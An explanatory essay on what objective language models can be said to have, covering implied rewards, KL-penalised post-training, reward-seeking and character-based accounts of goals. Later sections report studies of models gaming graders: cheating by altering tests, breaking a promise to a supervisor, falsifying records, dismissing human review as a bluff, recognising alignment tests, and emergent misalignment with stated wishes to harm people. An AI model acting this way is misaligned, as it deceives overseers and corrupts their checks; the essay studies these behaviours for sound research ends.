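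A next-token model never computes this sum, but Blondel and colleagues show that it can represent the same distributions. By the formula for $Q$, a token's score in the next-token model equals its reward plus the soft value of everything that could follow. Computing rewards from next-token scores takes only one subtraction per token, but computing next-token scores from rewards requires the value of every possible continuation, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the text.

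This bears on whether predicting one token at a time can teach a model to plan. In the example with the end reward, the first token earns no reward, but A scores higher than B because its continuations are worth more. Any model with the right next-token probabilities must have scores like these. Blondel and colleagues therefore argue that when next-token training produces models that fail at planning, the cause is the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the log-loss, not the log-loss itself. The conference's lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* goes a little further, claiming that a perfect next-word predictor acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance.

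The proof assumes that the model can store a separate score for every context. A real network has to estimate the value of all possible futures from past text alone, with a limited number of parameters. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence leaves out errors from training and approximation. They limit how much divergence wrong scores can cause, but the limit grows with the length of the response. If every score is within 0.01 of its ideal value, the divergence between the two distributions over responses of up to 100 tokens is at most 2 nats, which is still large. Their experiments confirm the equivalence only for tiny artificial language models, where they could compute the full sum.

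The word "value" can also suggest that the model compared possible continuations, which the mathematics does not require. The two-token model could be stored as a table of three rows, with the 0.8 in the first row. The logarithm of 0.8 would still be the soft value of starting with A, even though it was looked up without any comparison of AA and AB. Similarly, a network might reach the same accurate scores as a planner by memorising which openings are common. Telling planning from memorisation takes experiments on the network's internal activity, such as the ones on rhyming couplets.

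### Why there is always an objective

The construction works however bad the model is. An untrained network with random parameters is optimal for its own implied reward. A generator that gives each of 100,000 tokens the same probability is optimal for a reward of −11.5 for every token. Even in ordinary reward maximisation, a faulty thermostat that never heats is optimal if the reward is one point for every step without heating.

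Adding users and tools doesn't change this. The stepwise reward makes the value of every state zero, so the environment's response to an action doesn't affect which action is best. The logarithm of the model's own probability is therefore a valid implied reward in any environment, whether the model is a chat assistant or a coding tool.

Every policy has an implied reward, so having one is no evidence that a language model is an agent in any sense stricter than the basic definition. If any function is allowed, a system with no purpose behaves as if it had a utility function, just as a rational agent does.

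Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where they tried to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. They noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The entropy bonus rules out that solution, because an entropy-regularised agent with zero reward would make all complete texts equally probable, and no useful language model does that. But the bonus does not rule out the stepwise reward or any reward that shaping can produce from it.

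Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) applies the objection to utility functions over whole histories. Such a function can assign 1 to every history in which a system does what it actually does, and 0 to all the others. A robot that only twitches then maximises its expected utility. Shah was answering an argument that very capable systems must end up pursuing goals, because a system whose choices don't fit any utility function would accept needless losses. Since the twitching robot's choices do fit one, fitting a utility function isn't enough to make a system pursue goals in the way people worry about.

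A system's behaviour also depends on both its preferences and how it chooses, while an observer sees only the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that the same policy fits many combinations of the two. The two-token model could be an entropy-regularised maximiser of the stepwise reward. It could equally be a system that minimises the same reward with its sign reversed, or one that follows a fixed rule and has no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations can't identify the right combination, because these degenerate ones are about as simple as any that fit. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming how the system chooses.

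### When a reward would be informative

The usual reply is that a particular reward can be informative even though the existence of some reward is not. A chess program's moves in millions of positions largely follow from one short rule, a point for a win and nothing for a loss, together with some ability to search. The same rule can be used to predict moves in positions nobody has looked at. The logarithm of a language model's probabilities lacks both advantages as a reward, because writing it down takes all the model's billions of parameters and using it to predict the next token requires running the model.

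In linguistics, a description in terms of rewards did prove simpler. Optimality Theory, which spread through the field in the 1990s, replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating linguistic forms. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes the change as a move to simpler, direct descriptions of the rewards those procedures were apparently meant to obtain, and compares it to replacing a next-token model with an energy-based one. Finding a similarly short list of rewards that could replace a language model's probabilities would be a real discovery about the model.

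A short reward is not enough either. Suppose a generator writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 at every step, whatever came before. A reward of 1.386 for each A and 0 for each B accounts completely for its behaviour, for texts of any length. But the generator is only a weighted coin, and the reward is no shorter than "A comes up 80% of the time" and predicts nothing more. A reward is worth using only if it is simpler than a direct description of the behaviour, or if it keeps predicting correctly when circumstances change, such as when a developer gives the model a new tool. Some formal measures of goal-directedness penalise complicated goals for this reason.

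An implied reward can also be useful when it compares two models. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi$ the model afterwards, each token has the implied reward

$$T \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The reward is positive for tokens that training made more probable. Most of what the models before and after training have in common, such as grammar, cancels out.

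Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The implied reward changed mostly on the words containing these two errors, even though the training data had only compared whole summaries. The researchers present this as an early qualitative result, with a handful of examples.

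In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) use such rewards to generate responses. Their method writes the beginnings of several responses, discards those with a low implied reward and extends the rest. When a model was asked whether medieval people found unicorns easy to catch, it began one answer by agreeing and another by explaining that unicorns are mythical, and the second had the higher implied reward. The usual alternative is to write many complete responses and keep the one that a separate reward model scores highest. With the same amount of computation, the TreeBoN method won up to 65% of comparisons against this alternative, depending on the test. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%.

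These rewards mean little except in comparison with each other. Before DPO starts, the trained model and the original are identical, so every implied reward is zero. Once they differ, the average reward over responses from the original model must be negative, for the same mathematical reason that the divergence between two different distributions is positive. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implied reward fell even for the summaries that people had preferred, while the gap between preferred and rejected summaries widened.

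Searching too hard for high rewards also led to worse results. Rafailov and colleagues had the model keep several of the most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one, which under their equations amounts to searching for high reward. With five candidates, its summaries beat the ones people had preferred 10 to 15% more often, according to GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and won less often.

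Any two models define an implied reward of this kind, even if the second was trained on random preferences. The reward in these experiments was informative because the training used people's judgements, and because the reward then identified errors that nobody had marked.

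## The post-training reward as the objective

Developers choose the post-training reward before they train the model, whereas an implied reward is derived from the model's probabilities. Of the candidate objectives, the post-training reward is therefore the most like the textbook's performance measure, which a designer also chooses in advance and keeps outside the agent.

### What developers reward

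In learning from human preferences, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number that predicts these choices. In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues use, the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

If the reward model scores one response a point higher than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. When the language model later writes its own responses, the reward model gives each one a single score, at its last token.

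The reward is a prediction of what people would prefer, and people often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another. They also point out that language models can exploit a reward model's mistakes.

For tasks with checkable answers, a program replaces the reward model. It compares an answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This removes disagreement between annotators, but the reward covers only what the program checks, so code that passes by altering the tests gets the same reward as code that works.

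In long tool-using tasks, the reward usually depends on how the episode ends, such as whether the model bought the right product. In tests by He and colleagues on a simulated shopping site, a three-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,100 tokens per attempt. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt the score

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

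Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's score. If two of four attempts succeed, the tokens in those two get +1 and the tokens in the other two get −1. Unnecessary steps in a successful attempt therefore become more probable along with the rest of it.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Han and Hu state the goal of post-training as maximising expected reward. As in the two-token example, a model that maximised expected reward alone would give only the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and cite studies of translation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward made the output less fluent or less varied.

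The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The divergence $D$ is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given divergence. The best policy has a simple form:

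$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to one. (The soft value equations give the same solution token by token.)

Suppose a user asks how to warm up a cold room, and the model has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
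|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No idea" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| A vague suggestion | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Exact instructions | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At $\beta = 1$, the factors are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.793. Dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column. Halving $\beta$ squares the factors, to 1, 7.389 and 54.6.

This policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 at $\beta = 1$, so it scores 1.027. The starting model scores 0.7, which is its expected reward, because its divergence is zero. Always giving exact instructions yields a reward of 2, but the divergence of 1.609 reduces the score to 0.391. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability, no matter how high its reward is.

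### A maximiser held back, or a predictor updated

One way to read the formula is that the trained model is a reward maximiser constrained by the penalty. On this reading, the model would always give exact instructions without the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ constrains it less.

Korbak and colleagues prefer to read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior. Suppose the starting model writes 1,000 draft answers. A reviewer keeps them in the proportions that $e^r$ implies: all the exact instructions, 36.8% of the vague suggestions and 13.5% of the "No idea" answers. That leaves 200, 110 and 68 drafts, or 53%, 29% and 18%, the same shares as training with $\beta = 1$ produces. Sending the surviving drafts to a second reviewer with the same standards gives the column for $\beta = 0.5$. A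 model that predicted the surviving drafts would have the same probabilities as the reward maximiser.

The two readings always agree, because the penalised objective can be rewritten as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the score rises only if the policy moves closer to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of this for an agent's whole trajectory. But when the model uses tools, the policy may be unable to match the posterior. In the game with two boxes, updating on a high reward makes it more likely that the chosen box held the prize, but training can change only which box the model opens, not where the prize is.

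Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reading also explains why this kind of training works. Maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even though they aren't reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their account is preliminary and doesn't explain, for example, why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

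Their argument explains why a trained model keeps writing varied, fluent text, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a goal. As $\beta$ shrinks, the posterior concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, until the updated predictor behaves like an unrestrained maximiser. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started.

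Both readings also predict cheating. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) applies the penalised objective to tasks with checkable answers. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, training multiplies the probability of every passing response, relative to failing ones, by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that the starting model solves it 0.1% of the time, passes by altering the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the trained model cheats 90.5% of the time and solves the problem 9.1% of the time. A maximiser would cheat because that is the easiest way to get the reward, and a predictor would cheat because most passing responses to this problem are cheats.

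### Shaped by reward without seeking it

The formula describes how an ideally trained model behaves but not the process that produces that behavior. As with log-loss, training can raise the reward without producing a model that represents the reward and acts to increase it.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained with reward do not normally come to pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it still acts on habits that concern rubbish. If the robot pressed the button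 itself, this would train it to press the button again, which would not get rubbish into bins.

To the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red things. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mainly pursue other things. He accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser, since its formula contains the reward, but doesn't expect agents trained by reinforcement learning to resemble it. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

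*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a famous case in which an agent learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Researchers trained the agent to play a video game, rewarding it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. If somebody moves the coin, the agent can still avoid obstacles expertly, but it runs to the right instead of to the coin. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that only happened to coincide with the rewarded goal during training.

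An agent that cared only about its score would also have run to the right during training. The rewards alone therefore can't show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin, the right-hand end or the reward.

*Two notions of a goal* separates a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which is used to adjust the agent. Reward is a success metric because training uses it to adjust the model's parameters. After training ends, it can affect behaviour only through what the model has learned. Whether reward is also a target state for the model depends on what the model learned.

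### Why varied training might favour tracking the score

The opposing argument is that training on varied tasks favors a strategy that works across them. A habit such as running to the right helps in one game, and training strengthens it only there, whereas working out how a task will be scored and doing whatever scores well helps with mazes, sonnets and programming. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues expect continued reinforcement learning to make models more likely to find this strategy and rely on it. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

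If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one get the same scores, so training can't favour the well-meaning one. If the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeking model scores higher.

Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks could reinforce reward-focused thinking, but he says they would reinforce doing the rewarded activities just as much. His essay deals with particular algorithms, and he says he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

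The omission of pretrained models matters. The rubbish robot began with no concept of reward, so its early training could not strengthen thoughts about reward. A base model has already read about exams, automated tests and reinforcement learning, so from the start of post-training it can reason about how a task is scored. Training can then strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a higher score.

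### Whether models reason about their scoring

Models exploit flaws in their scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models trained on programming tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. But a model can exploit a flaw without being interested in reward. It could have learned to disable difficult tests, as the game-playing agent learned to run to the right.

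In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for explicit reasoning about scoring in copies of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. The copies came from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A second model read the written reasoning and flagged *metagaming*, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. As training went on, metagaming became more common on tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of samples with an explicit remark that the scenario looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

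In a scenario where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. But metagaming often had no clear effect on what the model did, and the rate of successful reward hacking in training remained very low.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test of what these models do when scoring and instructions conflict. The user asks for either an odd or an even number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that the other kind will be rewarded. The late copy of o3 followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released model. It sometimes did so even when told that humans would review any such case, and some of its reasoning dismissed this as a bluff. However, a hint in the prompt may itself look like a test or an instruction.

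### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing the models' beliefs through training rather than through the prompt. They generated thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents describing what various parties want from AI models. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards completing a task at all costs while its leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each version, using ordinary next-token prediction, and compared how the copies behaved. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

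In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late copy of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after extra training on documents saying that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when the documents said that it rewarded honesty. In both versions, this copy usually went against what the documents said the leadership wanted. For an early copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late copy already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before the extra training, so most of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty.

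The researchers also used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests and four copies of o3, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the balance between those two changed comparatively little, so the later copies are unlikely to have simply become more responsive to documents in general.

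To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four tests it measured a slight preference for the grader in the version trained to please users. They then tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents did not cover editing tests, so this version had apparently learned something broader than one way to cheat. The same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, gave an increase from 2 to 15 points.

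This is the best evidence so far that training on reward can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes will be rewarded. It goes against the view that reward only builds habits unrelated to reward. However, the evidence that this dependence grows with training comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training could have changed the models in other ways.

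The paper also cites Anthropic's findings about its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader without saying so. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A model that had only learned useful habits would not need such a representation.

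### Why a model might track its score

A model can follow its grader because it values a high score, or because a high score serves some other goal, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these two reasons. One researcher discussing the toy test wrote that the late copy of o3 might look like a simple reward-seeker, but "we can't tell what it is".

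Safety training makes this harder to tell. In the record-falsification scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped putting this reasoning into words. In a scenario where a high test score could prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose instead, from 23.5% to 54.5%.

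The Bayesian reading is also consistent with a model that tracks the grader. Text that scores well on many different tasks is more likely to come from a writer who knows how the tasks are scored, so a predictor updated on high rewards should increasingly write like one. If such a predictor were asked to keep a promise that would make it fail the task, it would estimate what a high-scoring writer would do, and that estimate would change with its beliefs about the grader.

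## The goals of the character, or of the prompt, as the objective

If a trained model writes like someone who wants a high score, the objective could belong to the character it is writing rather than to the network. The fourth candidate generalises this idea by treating the character as the agent. A helpful assistant, a burglar in a story and a tenant complaining about a cold flat then have different objectives, even when one network writes all three.

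### The rule and the characters

Conjecture's essay, which argues that prediction training gives a model no reason to steer its text, calls the model a *simulator* and its characters *simulacra*. The model is a rule for continuing text, much as physics is a rule for how the world continues. Two students sitting an exam are governed by the same laws of physics, but one may answer correctly and the other incorrectly, because what a student knows or wants is a property of the student. The essay likewise treats goals as properties of characters that come and go with the text while the rule stays fixed.

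The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers from *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a 2020 collection edited by Annette Zimmermann. Chalmers thought that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or to an engine that could drive many agents, and suggested assessing those systems, rather than GPT-3, for agency. In the same collection, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave an example in which GPT-3 continues as whichever character the prompt introduces, praising science as Sarah, who likes it, and disparaging it as Bob, who thinks it is nonsense.

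Conjecture's essay turns this into a general claim, the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, at any skill level up to the limit of its own abilities. The argument assumes that an agent can combine any goal with any level of intelligence, and that a good enough predictor can predict agents as it predicts anything else. Better prediction therefore doesn't have to produce more capable characters. For example, a model trained on beginners' chess games gets better at predicting beginners' blunders. The thesis describes an ideal model with no objective except prediction, so a network with an inner objective could be an exception. A real model is also limited by what its training text reveals about how a given character would behave.

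Characters fit the standard model more easily in a chat than in a story. In a chat, the character's percepts are the user's messages and its actions are its replies. In a story about a burglary, the same network writes the burglar's decisions and the guard's reactions, so it supplies both the policy $\pi$ and the environment $\rho$, and neither has to further the burglar's goal. Conjecture's essay points out that ambitious villains in fiction often fail through some oversight, so an oversight is a good prediction for the network to make. The burglar's goal can therefore explain why he breaks into a museum without explaining why he leaves his wallet there, which follows from the conventions of crime fiction.

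### Twenty questions

A character's goal may also be less definite than it looks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chat system to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and answer every question about it, whereas the model produces each answer as it goes, keeping it consistent with the earlier ones.

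To test whether the model settled on an object at the start, the user gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits its earlier answers, such as a kettle. The user then regenerates that last answer, and this time the model may say that it was thinking of a toaster. If the model had settled on an object at the start and answered from it, every regenerated answer would name the same one. Shanahan and colleagues describe the changing answers but give no measurements. Naming a kettle every time would not show that the model had settled on it at the start, because a kettle might be the only object that fits the earlier answers.

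They say the model keeps a *superposition* of objects, meaning a probability distribution over the objects consistent with the conversation so far. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents the alternatives. They extend the idea from objects to characters, including what those characters want.

Suppose a model is playing a used-car dealer, and the conversation so far would fit an honest dealer with probability 0.9 and a dishonest one with probability 0.1. The buyer asks about the mileage. An honest dealer would give a false figure 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. An accurate predictor therefore gives a false figure with probability

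$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059.$$

If the sampler draws the false figure, the probability that the dealer is dishonest rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. If it draws the true figure, the probability falls to about 5%. A human dealer lies because he intends to cheat the buyer, but here a random draw produced the lie, and the intention to cheat became probable afterwards.

Nobody could tell from one finished conversation that the model had not settled the dealer's intentions at the start. A model that chose the dealer's character at the start and kept to it would produce the same conversations with the same probabilities. The difference appears only when somebody reruns the model from the middle of a conversation, where a dealer with settled intentions would keep them but the model can give the dealer different intentions on different runs. So a goal can explain a complete transcript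 well even if nothing had that goal when the transcript began.

Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chat system could fix its choice of object early by writing the name in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models can do this in their written working, but if the harness deletes that working after each answer, as OpenAI advises for gpt-oss, the name will be gone by the second question. A dealer's goal written in the system instruction, however, stays in the context for the whole conversation.

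Once we specify a goal, we can test the predictions that follow from it. In another of Shanahan and colleagues' examples, one buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A model playing a dishonest dealer should adapt its lies to what each buyer knows, lying to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A model that merely makes things up should give different answers each time someone regenerates its reply. A model that plays a truthful character but has learned a false fact should repeat the same error to both buyers.

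### Inferring the writer

To play a dealer consistently, a model has to infer from the text what sort of dealer is speaking. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that next-token prediction can teach a model to do this. Writers form intentions from their beliefs about the world and their desires for how it should be, and those intentions shape what they write. The model is given only the text, but inferring what a writer believes and wants helps it predict what comes next. For example, a good continuation of "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else a writer who believes this would believe, even if few such writers exist.

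Andreas tested a simple version with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article had ten statements by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labelled by author. About 31% of the articles it then generated fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of its output matched that author's beliefs.

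The network as a whole believed neither set of statements, since it contradicted itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that it wasn't an agent of any of these kinds but could easily be made to act like one.

These authors had beliefs but no goals. For intentions, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and setting this unit to a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Wanting to praise a product is a very simple aim, though, and requires no choice between means.

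Andreas also gives a general test for telling a desire from a belief inside a system. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. In a thermostat, the current reading is a belief by this test, and the threshold of 20 is a desire. The test for desires is harder to apply to a language model, because the model often learns the character's goal from the same text that contains its observations.

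### Goals in the prompt

The most direct way to give a model a goal is to write it in the prompt. This goal is a percept, like the destination a passenger gives a taxi, whereas a performance measure kept by a judge is not.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built a system in which this goal is a number. They used the same kind of network as GPT, but trained it on records of games and simulated robots. Before each state and action, the record gives the total reward collected from that point to the end, called the *return-to-go*:

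$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_n, s_n, a_n.$$

The network learns to predict the actions. To use it, the researchers fill in the return they want, and the network produces an action that would be likely in a record with that return. They then subtract the reward it just earned from that return and have the network produce the next action.

Chen and colleagues tested their model on finding the shortest route through a network of connected points, where each step lowers the total score, or return, by one until the goal is reached. Suppose that, among the recorded walks from the starting point, only those that began by going left reached the goal in two steps. Asked for a return of −2, the model goes left. They trained it only on random walks, with no expert examples, and obtained optimal routes by having it generate the highest possible return at each point. Conjecture's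 essay cites this as proof that a predictor can outperform everyone it learned from.

Decision Transformer did about as well as a leading reinforcement learning method on three of four Atari games and far worse on the fourth, Qbert, scoring 15.4 against 104.2. Chen and colleagues also compared it with a network that only imitated the best recorded runs. On most tasks its results were close to those of the best such imitation. On one walking task, for example, it scored 74.0, while imitating the best tenth of the data scored 78.8. Asking for a high return may therefore often amount to selecting good examples to copy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the approach's central limitation is in *stitching*, which means joining good parts of different recorded runs into a better one.

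There is a further difference between predicting what successful players did and choosing what leads to success. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for an action, given the requested return, is

$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(R \mid a')\,P(a')}.$$

Suppose a safe action always yields a return of 5, and a gamble yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If someone requests a return of 10, the model always gambles, because every recorded 10 came from a gamble. Its average return is then 1, when the safe action would have yielded 5. The recorded 10s depended on luck, which the model can't reproduce by choosing the same action. This problem didn't arise on the fixed routes, because the same steps always led to the same place.

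The factor $P(a)$ can lead a model to choose worse actions even when the request is realistic. Suppose action A wins 90% of the time and action B 50%, but 90% of the recorded players chose B and the rest chose A. Given a win, the probability that the player chose A is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or one in six. A model that conditions on winning therefore usually picks B, the worse action. An agent that chose the action most likely to win would always pick A, however rarely other players chose it.

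The same applies to a base model whose prompt describes a conversation in which the dealer sells the car. If the model writes both sides, it can fulfil that description by inventing an eager buyer. With a real buyer, it controls only the dealer's lines, and the lines that usually come before a sale may be ones that work on people who have already decided to buy.

Reinforcement learning can correct this if developers give the model many different tasks and reward it for completing whichever one the prompt describes. Habits that accompanied success in the records without contributing to it then bring no reward. The model can be described as receiving a new objective with every prompt, or as having the single objective of doing what the prompt asks. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour as long as the prompt is clear. When it isn't, much depends on what the model infers about the user,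 and people who see the model as a character would say that the assistant's character matters in these cases.

### One character after post-training

A base model can write as different characters, such as Sarah or Bob, whereas a chat assistant keeps roughly the same personality across millions of conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work on Claude at Anthropic, explain that prediction training teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit this idea to several earlier writers. They attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant character, which they distinguish from the network and from the finished product.

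On their account, we can predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would have given that answer. One case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model they trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The code mentions neither, but a programmer who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious. The inference is the same as in the false mileage example, but here it changes the network's parameters and so affects every later conversation.

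If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the broader change doesn't occur. A malicious programmer and an obliging one would both comply, so the code is weak evidence of which one wrote it. Harmless habits also generalize beyond the training examples. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then said that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century.

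A general tendency to cause harm, strengthened by training, might explain the insecure-code result without characters, but it wouldn't explain the bird result. Models' internal activity also provides some evidence for characters. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another 2025 study, by a different group of Chen and colleagues, found *persona vectors*, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding one brings out the trait, and both prompts and training can shift a model along it. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training selects a character much as a prompt does.

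Post-training doesn't make the character completely stable. Lu and colleagues (2025) identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It also exists in base models, where it represents helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end of the axis, and it then behaved less like an assistant. Inserted text can also supply a goal. When somebody began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. More likely, the model produced a typical secret for an AI character.

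### Whether anything else has a goal

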